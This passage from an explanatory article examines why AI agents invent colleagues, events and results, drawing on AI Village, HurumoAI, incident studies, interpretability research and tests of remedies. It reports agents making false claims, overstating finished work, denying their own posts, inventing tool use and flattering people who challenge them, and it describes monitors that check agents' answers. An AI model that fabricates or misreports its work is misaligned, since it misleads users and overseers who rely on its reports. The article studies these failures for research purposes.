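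Agents can forget false claims as well as true ones. During the same project, Gemini 2.5 Pro made pictures for the event, had trouble sharing them, gave up and forgot that they existed. AI Village does not know why the list stayed in the group's memory when the pictures didn't. The list may have lasted because four agents were writing about it every day.

A note can also contain instructions for later work. According to Kozobarich, the agents wrote that all future outreach should include Heifer International's supposed validation of their benefits tool. By the end, they claimed that Heifer's teams used the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people. She also cites an experiment on the "Mandela effect", a false memory shared by many people. Researchers had agents read group discussions in which other agents offered persuasive but false evidence, and the agents who read them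 later adopted the false claims as memories.

### A chief executive with an invented past

In the summer of 2025, the journalist Evan Ratliff began building HurumoAI, a start-up staffed by agents, for his podcast *Shell Game*. The agents could phone, email and chat, and each had its own memory. Ratliff explains how one of them acquired a life story in Clearer Thinking's *What happens when your co-workers are AIs?* (2026).

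The agent, Kyle Law, was the company's chief executive. Its instructions described little more than a start-up person who was thinking of co-founding a company. When Ratliff phoned and asked it to say more about itself, it said it had gone to Stanford and worked at two earlier start-ups, one of them in financial technology. None of this was in its instructions. Its answers went into a Google document that served as its memory and that it consulted in later conversations. When asked again, it gave the same history, and each retelling reinforced it. Ratliff thinks the document now runs to about 300 pages.

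The first answer was hardly a false report, because Ratliff had asked an agent playing a person to describe that person. An actor improvising the part might have said much the same. But the invented degree went into the same document as real events from the agent's work. From then on the agent was reading from its record, so anyone who checked its answers against its memory would have found no mistake.

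The agents also made up a lot about their work. One might phone to say that the company had done user testing and had 200 users, when no testing had taken place. Asked about their weekends, they described hikes near San Francisco. When Ratliff discussed replacing Kyle with another agent, Megan Flores, it often ended the call by saying it had another meeting. In Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, he estimates that about 10% of what the agents told him was invented, though this seems to be an impression rather than a count. The system recorded each conversation in the agents' memories, presumably including the claims about user testing. However, Kyle's background is the only invention that Ratliff traces from the first phone call into the document and back out in later conversations.

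People outside the company could add to these memories. If a stranger wrote to Kyle and made up a trip they had taken together, the agent would agree and invent details about where they had eaten. The exchange then went into its memory, which recorded the stranger as an old acquaintance.

A gap can open even when the answer is in storage. Kyle occasionally denied being an AI, although its stored information included the fact that it was one. The full document probably didn't fit into the prompt, and Ratliff and his collaborator, the AI researcher Maty Bohacek, struggled to control which parts the agent retrieved. Failed retrieval can't easily explain the shop agent's blazer, though, since models normally receive the whole system prompt every time.

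Ratliff warns that without seeing the full prompt, nobody can tell how much of such an experiment is staged, and this applies to his own company. He had prompted the agents to act as start-up employees, and employees go hiking and have meetings, so the second view explains those inventions without any fault in memory. Memory better explains why Kyle's university stayed the same from one call to the next.

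### The wrong Claude

An agent can also misremember who did something. On 27 November 2025, the agents in the AI Village were writing blogs, and a reader had asked in a comment on Claude Opus 4.5's blog whether the model was too gullible for long tasks. Opus 4.5 replied and told the other agents in the group chat.

Another agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then falsely claimed that the reader had asked the question on its own blog and that it had mentioned this earlier. It searched its four posts, found no such comment and reported that this was the day's fourth "false completion", a task that an agent wrongly believes it has finished.

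Opus 4.5 noted that the comment would have been on its own blog, but it still checked whether it had really replied. It clicked the comment icon, which opened an empty reply form, and wrongly took this as proof that it had never answered. It declared a "confirmed hallucination" and posted another reply, then found both replies on the page. It still published an article about gullibility that said it had hallucinated the first reply, and withdrew the claim only after a reader pointed out that the reply was real. Meanwhile, Claude Opus 4.1 had mistaken itself for Opus 4.5 and written its own article in response to the same comment.

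In this episode, Sonnet 4.5 gave itself a part in a real event and Opus 4.5 came to disbelieve something it had done, but nobody invented a person. A system that knows its past only through text can easily make either error. A person who had written the reply would probably remember doing so, whereas Opus 4.5 had to decide between its notes, a colleague's report and a confusing web page.

Sonnet 4.5 looked for the comment on the wrong blog even though the record included the author's name. In the message announcing the false completion, it correctly named Opus 4.5 as the agent that had reported replying.

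### Error messages turned into news

The AI Village and HurumoAI were partly experiments to see what agents would do. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) studies a system built for everyday use, a personal assistant that had been running since March 2026. It carried out about 40 scheduled jobs, such as writing a daily digest, and sent the results through messaging apps to Wu, the independent researcher who owns and operates it.

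The study covers 22 incidents from 9 April to 2 June. In each, something failed while every automated check passed. Wu sorted the incidents by how the failure escaped notice.

| Class of failure | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The computer behaves differently from the one used for development | 1 | A monitoring program stops on an unusual character |
| The code rests on a wrong assumption | 4 | A program looks for a file in the wrong places |
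| The software hides an error or strips out its cause | 5 | An alert arrives with no usable information |
| The system turns bad input into a plausible false account | 4 | A digest reports a crisis that never happened |
| Someone skips a step, or a diagnostic tool fails | 8 | A new job never runs because nobody scheduled it |

The false crisis began when a malformed character in text from the web cut a request short, causing the model's server to return an error. A logging fault then put the error messages where summaries of the owner's notes belonged. The next model in the chain, which was instructed to find themes in this material, wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", and the system sent it to the owner as a routine report.

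In another incident, the system saved an automatic alert in the chat history as if the assistant had written it. Thirty-six minutes later, the owner asked an unrelated question. The model replied that it had received a follow-up task about the alert, although no such task existed, and told the owner to change a security setting on the computer.

The third case involved an evening digest. The system gave the model a list of research papers relevant to the owner's project, without labeling what the list was for. The model inferred that the project had been released and announced the release, with a version number from the project's internal records and a made-up source label.

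The remaining fabrication came from a backup script rather than a language model. When the model failed to write a weekly review, the script sent out leftover headings instead, and a status file recorded that the model had written the review. For several weeks, the result looked plausible enough to pass a casual reading.

Wu traces all four cases to polluted context and argues that in each the model behaved as trained, by continuing whatever text it received. That can't be right for the weekly review, because a script produced it, and it fits some of the other cases better than others. The model that wrote about a crisis had received almost nothing but error messages. The model that announced a release had a list of real papers, and it introduced the error itself by changing "relevant papers" to "released".

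Wu's defences mostly control what reaches the model. The system now keeps error messages out of the channels that carry data and removes alerts from the chat history before assembling the context. It labels each outside source with one of five credibility levels. Prompts also include warnings against fabrication, some of which forbid exact phrases from past incidents, and the model must mark the evidence for claims that link different fields as strong or weak. In one job, the patterns Wu targeted, which were long causal chains and claims of necessity, fell by 53% to 92%. These patterns didn't include invented people or meetings, and the figures don't separate the effect of the labels from that of the other changes.

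An audit of the first 15 incidents found that the system's existing checks could not have fully prevented any of them, while the checks added afterwards would block 13 from happening again. People reading the output had noticed about 70% of the failures.

The study covers one system with one owner. Wu and an AI assistant, Claude, helped build the system and classified the incidents with no independent check, and Claude drafted the paper. The study includes only failures that someone eventually noticed. Still, it shows that a false report can start with an ordinary software fault, which someone looking only at the model's answer would miss.

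### Recording where a statement came from

*Provenance* is a record of where a statement in the context came from. A note about Sarah would link to the email or call log it came from, and a missing link would show that the note had no source. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, recommends that each new memory include its type of source, the time, the agent that wrote it, the supporting evidence and any changes since. Without these details, someone checking the memory later can judge only whether it sounds right.

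Several current memory systems discard this information. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) lists one that loses a fact's source when it updates the fact and another that keeps no sources after it rewrites its log. The paper comes from the developers of a competing system, but storing memories as short pieces of plain text naturally leads to this problem.

*Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) sets out stricter rules. It gives separate types to what the agent observed, what someone reported to it and what the model supplied. The software may combine these into new notes, but it must never relabel something the model supplied as an observation. Under this rule, "Sarah" would still be marked as a guess no matter how many times the notes were summarized.

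They also deal with repetition. Let $R_u$ be the set of acceptable original sources behind a record $u$. Two records $u$ and $v$ count as independent evidence only if

$$R_u \neq \emptyset, \quad R_v \neq \emptyset \quad \text{and} \quad R_u \cap R_v = \emptyset$$

The two records must each have an acceptable source, and they must not share any sources. Sonnet's empty file and any notes the other agents made about the mailing list would all trace back to o3's message, so together they would count as one report from o3.

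He and Yu tested their rules on 24 cases that they wrote themselves. The rules let through none of the 19 unsupported claims and kept all five supported ones, while a simpler method that only tagged sources let through 18 of the 19. The test shows that the program follows its rules, but it involved no language model, so it doesn't show that an agent using the program would invent less. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) provides some evidence from models. It draws on psychologists' work on how people judge where a memory came from, and its labelled memory beat existing systems on two tests of long-term memory. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026), recording the reasons for each stored conclusion was nearly as safe as rechecking everything and took 37% fewer checks in the main setting, provided that the agent had actually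 written them down.

That condition matters because a model can make up a label as easily as a name. The false release in Wu's system came with an invented source. The software would have to write the labels itself, from its own logs of calls and messages.

Agents also have to act on the labels. In a game the AI Village agents played, some of them secretly became saboteurs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally posted that it was one, then denied posting it. Kozobarich reports that another agent produced accurate, time-stamped logs, but Sonnet insisted that the others had confused its private memory with the public chat. Some of the others couldn't find the message, and the agent that had first noticed it apologised for spreading unverified information.

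### Where the first invention comes from

Memory is a much better explanation for why inventions last than for why they first appear. AI Village describes o3 as inventing the mailing list "for no apparent reason", and no account mentions a real list that a summary had dropped. Kyle named a university when its memory was nearly empty. In *MemDoctor*, the researchers planted the errors themselves. The false tip to the Philadelphia police came from a short task on a single web page, where the agent had no long history to lose.

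Results from *Vending-Bench* (2025), a test in which agents run a simulated vending business, also count against a simple version of this view. Agents often failed after misjudging their situation, for example by believing that an order had already arrived. But performance generally stalled well after the context had filled up, so the breakdowns were not directly related to it filling up, and a sudden overload is an unlikely cause. This timing is weaker evidence against gradual loss, because an agent with a full context keeps losing old material and might not need the missing part until much later.

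Someone who holds the fourth view can answer that missing records create the occasion for inventing. An agent with a complete log can look up whom it wrote to, while an agent with a one-line summary has to guess or admit that it doesn't know. Some simple arithmetic separates the two effects. Suppose an agent meets $g$ gaps per session and fills a share $f$ of them with inventions that go into its notes, and a share $s$ of its false notes survives from each session to the next. The number of false notes then settles at

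$$n = \frac{g f}{1 - s}$$

If each session has two gaps, the model fills 10% of them with inventions, and 80% of false notes survive from one session to the next, the agent carries one false note on average. If survival rises to 95%, it carries four, although the model invents no more often. Better records would lower $g$, and better checks would lower $s$. But if $f$ were zero, even a terrible memory would contain no inventions, and $f$ depends on how the model responds to a gap, which is the subject of the other three views.

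Memory may also turn a harmless placeholder into a false claim. According to Tekofsky, o3 habitually made up plausible placeholder data when it couldn't find the real thing, and then forgot that the data was fake. If the 93 contacts on the mailing list began that way, they became a false claim only when o3 lost track of the fact that they were placeholders, so memory helped cause the falsehood. This is only a guess, since nobody has published a log that shows o3 writing a placeholder first. Kyle's degree followed a similar path from improvisation to record.

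The AI Village can't settle the question because it runs one copy of each model with one accumulated memory. Tekofsky points out that this makes it impossible to separate a model's habits from the effects of what that copy has stored. A better test would start many copies of an agent from the same point, give half of them complete logs and the other half summaries, and count new inventions separately from repeated ones. If the summaries increased only the repeats, memory would merely preserve inventions. If the agents with summaries also invented more new people, the missing records would be part of the cause.

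## Does the model register that the person is invented?

The four views imply different states of the model when the shop agent reported its talk with Sarah. If the model was only continuing text, it may not have marked her as real or unreal at all. If it was filling a place in a script, she may have belonged to a character's world, like a colleague in a novel. If training had rewarded it for finished answers, it could have been bluffing, and if its memory held a false note, it could have been misinformed. The report would read the same in every case, so its wording can't show which state the model was in.

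### Four ways to write the same false sentence

The cases differ in what the model represents about the event and in the purpose of the statement. *Represent* here means only that some internal state of the model carries the information and can affect what it writes, not that the model is conscious. The purpose of a model's statement is harder to determine, but the conditions under which the model does and doesn't make it give some evidence.

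| | What the model represents | What the statement is for |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The talk with Sarah took place | Telling the reader what happened |
| Performance | The talk belongs to a part that the model is writing | Keeping the part going |
| Lie | No such talk took place | Making the reader believe that it did |
| Indifference | Nothing about the talk's truth that affects the sentence | Sounding like a proper report |

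The idea of indifference comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, he says that a liar misrepresents the facts or his beliefs about them, while a bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to. A dinner guest who talks at length about a wine he has never tasted is bullshitting even if he happens to be right, because he would have talked the same way if he had been wrong.

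"ChatGPT is bullshit", a 2024 article by the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, applies this idea to language models. They call speech soft bullshit when the speaker has no concern for the truth, and hard bullshit when the speaker also means to mislead people about what he is doing. They are confident that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, because its makers built it to write convincing text, and if it has no intentions, it can't intend to convey the truth. They accept that this makes its true statements bullshit too. By that standard, the shop agent was bullshitting both when it addressed Axel by his real name and when it mentioned Sarah, so the label can't explain why one name was real and the other wasn't.

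*Large language models and their big bullshit potential* (Fisher, 2024) uses a narrower definition that researchers could test. Under this definition, a model bullshits if it responds to a request for facts without first assessing whether its answer is true. Fisher argues that models can do this but don't have to, given suitable safeguards. In Sarah's case, researchers would test whether anything in the model assessed the truth of the report before the model wrote it.

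### A signal for unfamiliar names

Models have something like an assessment of whether they know a name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found it in two small Gemma 2 models from Google and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the Wikidata database and asked each model for facts about them. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they dropped the cases in between.

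They then recorded the model's internal activity at the last token of each name. This activity is a long list of numbers that mean little individually. A *sparse autoencoder*, a second network, breaks the list down into a much larger set of components, of which only a few are active at a time. For each component $j$, the researchers calculated

$$s_j = f_j^{\text{unknown}} - f_j^{\text{known}}$$

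where the two terms on the right are the shares of unknown and known names that activate it. A component that responded to every unknown name and no known one would score 1. The best ones, in the middle layers of the network, scored high for all four kinds of entity. One of them responded to a made-up player called Wilson Brown, the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and a non-existent film called "20 Angry Men".

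Next, the researchers changed the strength of these signals to see whether this changed the models' answers. They used the chat versions of the models, which Google had trained to decline some questions, and asked 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown" signal made the smaller Gemma model decline almost every time. When they altered the model so it couldn't produce this signal, it declined much less often. The model normally declined questions about Wilson Brown, but it invented facts about him when the researchers strengthened the "known" signal. The effects were weaker in the larger models.

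Asking the model directly whether it was sure it knew an entity was less informative, because it favored "yes" even for unknown entities. A model can therefore contain a signal that a name is unfamiliar and still answer that it knows the name.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced a related process in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found "can't answer" components that are active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. A familiar name activates "known answer" components, which suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answered basketball. When asked the same about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it apologised and declined to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" components for the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

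The same process can fail without any interference. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. His name was apparently familiar enough to suppress the default refusal, even though the model did not retrieve a paper he had written. When the researchers weakened the familiarity components, the model eventually declined to answer. Lindsey (2026) notes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that the mechanism for recognising an entity seems separate from those that retrieve facts about it. The Karpathy answer therefore looks like a case in which the model's check ran but gave the wrong result.

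This circuit is only part of the explanation. Anthropic's researchers had to use very strong interventions, and activating the "unknown name" components was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan.

The model in their work also fabricated a small event. On a task that required the cosine of 23,423, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation in its internal activity, but their method misses some of what a model does, so they couldn't rule one out. They called the claim bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense. In another version, a user suggested an answer to the problem, and the model worked backwards from it while presenting its steps as an ordinary calculation. The two false accounts came from different processes, which a reader could not have known from the text.

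### Why an ordinary name is harder

In the experiments on famous names, a person supplied the name and the model had to recall a fact about it. The shop agent wrote "Sarah" itself, and presumably nobody had asked whether it knew her. A signal that appears at the end of a name comes too late to stop the model from writing that name. The signal could still make the next sentence more cautious, but the model would be writing that sentence with "Sarah" already in its context.

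A first name alone also doesn't identify anyone. The model has read about many Sarahs, so it is unclear whether the name should count as known or unknown. Ferrando and colleagues tested only players, films, cities and songs, and they warn that the awareness they found may be specific to recalling facts.

Even a perfect signal of this kind might not help, because it would show only whether the model had learned about a person during training. Axel Backlund, a co-founder of a small company, may have been almost as unfamiliar to the model as Sarah. If both names triggered the "unknown" signal, the model could not use it to tell the real contact from the invented one. The agent's messages should include an exchange with Axel and none with Sarah, so the model would have had to check its report against them to register that Sarah was invented.

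### What agents report about their own work

Several studies from 2026 test this kind of comparison, mostly with agents that write software. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes *overclaims* from hallucinations in general because a researcher can check an overclaim against tool records that are already in the agent's context. The paper cites an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of episodes of misaligned behaviour. The share of all sessions with a false report could be far smaller.

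An agent may have the record and still misread what it implies. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 235 of the claims (69.3%) overstated the success of a task. For example, one agent raised a program's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything. The page still requested only 100 results, so the new default had no effect. Another agent sent its changes to the wrong branch of the project and reported that it was done. These look like errors, in which each agent did some real work but drew the wrong conclusion about its result.

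Other reports fit the idea of a script better. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares agents' plans with what they did and what they later reported. The reports mentioned only about one action in eleven. When an agent had departed from its plan, its report tended to drift back towards that plan, and the drift was greater when the agent had departed further. A model that writes how such a job usually goes would produce this pattern, but so would one that was covering up a change of plan.

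A model may also have the relevant fact available and fail to use it. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), agents had to move around blocked cells, and in three cases an agent tried to walk into a wall. When asked about the same position, the model correctly said that the way was blocked. Three cases are very few, but they show why a correct answer to "Did you ever talk to a Sarah?" would not prove that the shop agent had lied. The model might have been able to work out the truth when asked but not used it when writing the report.

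A missing record does not always explain a false report. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) found in *The Agent Knew* that agents' false reports about unauthorised actions mostly persisted even when the agents were shown the true activity log.

### Can a model recognise its own words?

If a model could recognise its own inventions, it might identify Sarah as one when she reappeared in its notes. Earlier studies found that models have some ability to recognise text they have written. In experiments that Anthropic first published in 2025, its researcher Lindsey examined how this might work.

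In one of them, he showed a model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. He then replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually replied that it was an accident. It could have judged this just from how odd "bread" was as an answer, or it could have used traces of what it had been about to say.

To find out, Lindsey used *concept injection*. He recorded the pattern of internal activity that goes with a concept and added it to the model's activity while it processed something else. When he injected "bread" at the original sentence, before the forced answer, the model became more likely to accept the word as its own, and it made up a reason for having thought of it. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, injecting the matching word reduced the number of apologies. Injecting an unrelated word didn't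 have the same effect, and neither did injecting the matching word after the forced answer. So the model's verdict depended at least partly on its earlier internal state.

This check probably wouldn't have caught Sarah, because it detects words that someone else has put into the model's answer, and the shop agent wrote her name itself. Its internal state just before the name would have favoured "Sarah", or at least a name of that kind, so the model could correctly conclude that it had meant to write the name, but that wouldn't show it had met her. The check would be weaker still in a later session, because an agent's notes preserve the words it wrote but not the internal state that produced them.

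In another experiment, Lindsey told models that he might inject a thought and asked them to report any that they noticed. Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best settings. None of Anthropic's production models reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection. In one failed trial, the model denied noticing anything after an injection of "ocean" but added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed", so the concept had still affected its words.

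Lindsey calls this ability highly unreliable and says the models may make up other details about their supposed experiences. He also says injection is an unnatural situation for a model. The models he tested included Claude Sonnet 3.7, which ran the shop, but Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best.

### Arguing, apologising and explaining

Without access to a model's internal activity, people have to judge from its behaviour. When Andon Labs told the shop agent that Sarah didn't exist, the agent argued. A liar might do that, but so might someone who sincerely remembered the conversation, or a model writing the part of an angry shop owner. The correction did not immediately change what the model wrote, but that is little evidence about whether the model represented the correction as true.

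An agent's quick apology doesn't prove that it knew the person was invented. Suppose, with made-up figures, that agents apologise for 80% of their errors and 70% of their lies when someone points them out. If an error and a lie seemed equally likely beforehand, an apology raises the chance of an error only from 50% to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.70), or about 53%. In the AI Village, Claude Opus 4.5 even confessed to hallucinating a reply that it had actually posted.

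Asking the agent why it invented someone may not help either. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort, 2026) compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with what they did in nine kinds of test, such as whether they would give in to pushback or lie under pressure. The correlation was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items, but their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched their own behaviour just as well, at 0.28. The models also described themselves more favourably than other agents. Blandfort tested predictions, and explanations after the event might be more accurate. Still, a model that explains why it invented a colleague may only be giving a general theory of why AI systems do so.

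The invented security meeting is better evidence against a simple lie, because it first appeared in the agent's own notes. But the agent may have been preparing the excuse it then gave employees, and a model continuing a prank script would write the same note. Even if the first version was a performance, a later session that read the note and relied on it would be repeating the story by mistake.

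The self-serving claims in the AI Village emails look more like lies, but a model that had learned to write promotional copy would make such claims whether or not it represented them as false.

### People who confabulate

The medical meaning of *confabulation* seems to avoid this problem, because it describes false accounts given without intent to deceive. Doctors see it in Korsakoff syndrome, a memory disorder caused by a lack of vitamin B1, usually after years of heavy drinking. It can also follow bleeding or injury that affects the front of the brain. A patient who has been in hospital for weeks may describe a day at the office when asked about yesterday. Some patients act on such memories, for instance by trying to leave for a meeting.

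Confabulating patients clearly resemble the shop agent. Their accounts are fluent and fit an ordinary life, and they may defend them against obvious evidence. Just as missing records aren't enough to make an agent invent people or meetings, memory loss isn't enough to cause confabulation. Many people with severe amnesia simply say they don't remember. Researchers often suggest that confabulating patients also have trouble checking whether a memory is real or belongs to the present.

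Patients' false memories differ from the shop agent's claims in both source and cause. Patients often recall real events from their own past, such as a job they once had, but place them at the wrong time. The shop agent had never had a body, so its claim about a blazer can't have been a misplaced memory. The closest match among agents is probably when an agent retrieves an old, correct note and treats it as current. The patients' false memories also result from disease or injury, whereas the shop's model was in its normal working state.

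A patient who confabulates believes the story, but it is disputed whether a language model has anything like a belief about Sarah. Pantsar and Fabry (2024) argue in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes* that chatbots do not hallucinate, confabulate or bullshit, and that these comparisons with human minds don't help us understand chatbots' factual mistakes. That is a fair objection to using the terms as explanations, but they are more useful as hypotheses, because the right experiment should distinguish a sincere error from an indifferent guess.

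### Separating an error from a lie

A report is a lie only if the model represents it as false when writing it and the report depends on the reader being deceived. Neither condition is enough by itself. A novelist represents a character as unreal without lying to anyone, and an honest writer may drop a doubtful claim after learning that the reader will check it.

An experimenter could test both conditions by saving the shop's conversation just before the first mention of Sarah and running many copies from that point. This would first require an internal signal that distinguishes true from false reports of logged conversations, works for ordinary first names, and can tell Axel from Sarah. Every copy would read the message log before reporting on restocking. After the copies had read it, the experimenter would tell half of them that the report's reader also had the log, and the other half that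 the reader could not check.

The clearest sign of deception would be a report about Sarah that the model internally marked as false and wrote mainly when the reader couldn't check it. If the model marked the report as true regardless of what the reader could see, the report would be an error. If the model marked it as false but wrote it just as often for readers with the log, it would look more like a performance, and the model should stop claiming Sarah exists when asked to step out of the role and say what happened. Indifference would be the hardest to establish, because an experimenter who found no signal that the model marked the report as true or false might have missed it.

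If the false reports used to find the signal were also more detailed than the true ones, the signal might respond to detail instead of falsehood. To rule this out, the experimenter would have to test it on true and false reports with the same wording, changing only the log.

Anthropic ran the shop and has studied the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 3.7, so it is in the best position to try this, but it has not reported doing so. People without access to the model's internals could still vary what the reader knows. If the agent mentioned Sarah less often to readers who had the log, that would be a reason to suspect a lie. But a model that doesn't register whether Sarah is real might also write more carefully for a reader who can check.

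## Do better tools, instructions or newer models stop it?

Each view of why agents invent people suggests a remedy. If the model is only continuing its text, stating plainly in that text what is missing should help. If it is playing a part in a script, giving it a different role should change what it invents. Developers could also reward a model for admitting gaps, or give it better records and check its claims against them. A remedy that works is only weak evidence for the view behind it, because two or three views could explain why the same added sentence helped.

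The best controlled tests measure invented figures and tool results, not invented colleagues, so they apply to the Sarah case only by analogy.

### Saying that something is missing

An agent often learns that it lacks a fact when a tool fails to supply it. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) varied how clearly the tool reported the failure. They wrote 1,024 requests for exact values in fictional company systems, such as a bank account balance. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to call a tool, which returned an unusable result however often the model retried. Some results were clearly marked as failures. Others were marked as successful but contained a garbled value, an outdated one or nothing.

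Their main measure is the dishonest rate,

$$DR = \frac{N_F + N_U}{N}$$

where $N_F$ is the number of responses that give a value without any warning, $N_U$ the number that refuse for a made-up reason, such as a policy that doesn't exist, and $N$ the total. In the main analysis of 688 requests, the rate was 14.1% under a prompt that told the model to base its answer on the tool's output. It was zero when the tool reported an error, and 45.3% when the tool reported success but had blacked out the value.

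These figures overstate how often the model made up a value, because passing on garbled characters as the answer also counts as fabrication. The case closest to the shop is an empty result, such as a message that the query ran and found no rows, which is much like an agent looking up its contact at a supplier and finding nobody. The model was dishonest in 8.1% of the empty-result cases.

The researchers then added one sentence to the prompt requiring the model to write a status line, OK or FAILED, before it answered. Dishonest responses fell from 97 (14.1%) to 6 (0.87%). Ninety-two responses improved and one got worse. Every lookup in the benchmark failed, so this comparison can't show whether the status line also makes a model reject good data.

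The first view easily explains the result, because an exact balance is unlikely to come next once the model has written "FAILED". But the sentence also gives the model an acceptable alternative to answering, a remedy that follows from the third view. Sethi and colleagues favour something like the latter explanation. The compliance officer in the banking experiment could similarly say that a matter was under review, and also invented less.

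Agents sometimes give confident wrong answers even after a clear error message. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents 30 multi-step tasks and made particular tool calls fail, for a total of 2,100 runs. The agents ended with a confident wrong answer in 14.7% of runs when a call timed out and in 15.3% when the computer refused permission. Unlike Sethi and colleagues' model, which had only one tool, these agents had eight, so after an error they could look elsewhere and build an answer on whatever they found.

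The highest rate, 38.3%, came from results that looked normal but lacked part of the data. In one case, an agent reported total revenue of $32,000, the sum of half the rows, when the true figure was $48,750. Agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in only 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried it once or not at all. In both experiments, agents invented most when nothing indicated that information was missing. The published part of the shop's prompt did not mention that the agent had no named contact.

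### Changing the instructions

For the second view, the closest research to a comparison between a shop owner and a stock-keeping program changed a prompt in other ways.

Sethi and colleagues found a dishonest rate of 10.2% under a neutral prompt with no instructions about tool output. Under the standard prompt of CrewAI, a software package for building agents, the rate was 24.7%, although that figure comes from a simpler test procedure. CrewAI's prompt also had the firmest instruction to give a final answer. The researchers read the standard prompts of nine such packages and found no instructions on what to do when a tool fails. Pressure to answer explains these differences at least as well as role does.

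*AgentAM* (2026) comes closer to separating an invented event from an invented fact. It describes an assistant for metal 3D printing that was supposed to run a physical model of the printing process and report the results. Without its tools but with its usual prompt, the assistant wrote a made-up tool call in 612 of 755 answers. With a neutral prompt it wrote none, but it still gave predictions, verdicts or recommended settings in 90% of its answers to 505 requests for the physical model's output. It presented these as the output of a model or database in only 5% of the answers, and it never said that no such model was available.

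The new prompt removed most claims that a program had run, but the unsupported numbers remained. This roughly fits the second view, since an assistant whose role doesn't include tools has no reason to report using them. A simpler explanation is that the usual prompt showed the model what a tool call looks like, and the model copied the format.

### Rewarding a question

Yin and colleagues still have the best controlled result for the third view. Their retraining made a model invent fewer tools, but it also made the model worse at ordinary tool tasks. A gentler approach is to train an agent to ask questions.

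*CLEAT* (2026) presents a method for teaching an agent to judge when a question is worth asking. When instructions lacked a needed detail, the trained agent asked 85.6% of the time. An agent that asked about everything would score 100% on that measure while wasting people's time, so the researchers also tested the trained agent on complete instructions. Overall, it made the right choice in 83.95% of cases. Both figures were the highest among the methods compared. Some methods that asked about equally often differed widely in how well they chose, so an agent with a high asking rate can still ask many needless questions.

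These results show that training can change how a model responds to a gap. They don't show that ordinary training created the problem, since training could fix a problem that something else caused.

### Checking the answer against a record

Kaynar and colleagues also tested a remedy that fits the fourth view. A second program, the Monitor, watches the agent, sends it advice after errors and checks its final answer against what the tools returned. If none of the main values in the answer appears in any tool output, the Monitor sends the answer back. It also recalculates sums and averages from the rows the agent retrieved. The agent can then revise its answer once.

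| Outcome of the run | Without the Monitor | With the Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 45.6% | 56.3% |
| Fabricated answer | 17.3% | 10.8% |
| Honest failure | 37.1% | 32.9% |

Honest failures fell too, so the agents did not become more honest by giving up more often. An earlier version of the check, which asked a language model whether each answer looked fabricated, blocked too many correct answers. Of its 118 vetoes, 39 hit correct answers and 46 hit wrong ones. Replacing the model's judgment with a comparison in code made the check usable. Checking records may not account for all of the improvement, though, because the Monitor's advice came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents.

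This check would probably miss Sarah. It rejects an answer only if none of the main values has a source, so "I arranged Thursday's delivery with Sarah" would pass if a tool had returned the word "Thursday". The false revenue total might pass too, because $32,000 was the sum of the rows the agent had. To catch an invented colleague, the software would have to look up every name separately. It would then also block true reports about people not yet in its records, such as new customers.

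The printing assistant had a cruder guard, which blocked answers that looked like made-up tool output. It stopped all 612 answers with invented tool calls and none of the 29 legitimate answers that needed no tool. Fabrications that didn't look like tool output could still get through.

Sometimes the scaffold causes the false report. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined runs with wrong results from 13 models and found fabricated tool use in 0.0% to 42.5% of those runs, depending on the model. Among the commercial models, 469 of these runs contained no tool call. In 462 of them, the model had written a tool request and a final answer in the same response. The scaffold accepted the answer and ended the run before the tool could start, so the model's guess at the result became its report. One open model made tool calls in 61% of runs with this scaffold and in 93.5%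 with a different interface.

A person can check the model's output, but the model may push back, as the shop agent did. According to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, when consultants in a Harvard study challenged a model's mistakes, it tried harder to persuade them, partly through flattery.

### The shop's second phase

Anthropic and Andon Labs applied many remedies at once in the second phase of the shop trial, which Anthropic described in December 2025. They replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and revised the instructions. They also gave the agent a system for tracking customers, suppliers and orders, an inventory that always showed what it had paid for each item, a web browser, and a tool for setting reminders. The agent could also create payment links, so it no longer needed a Venmo account like the one it had invented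 earlier.

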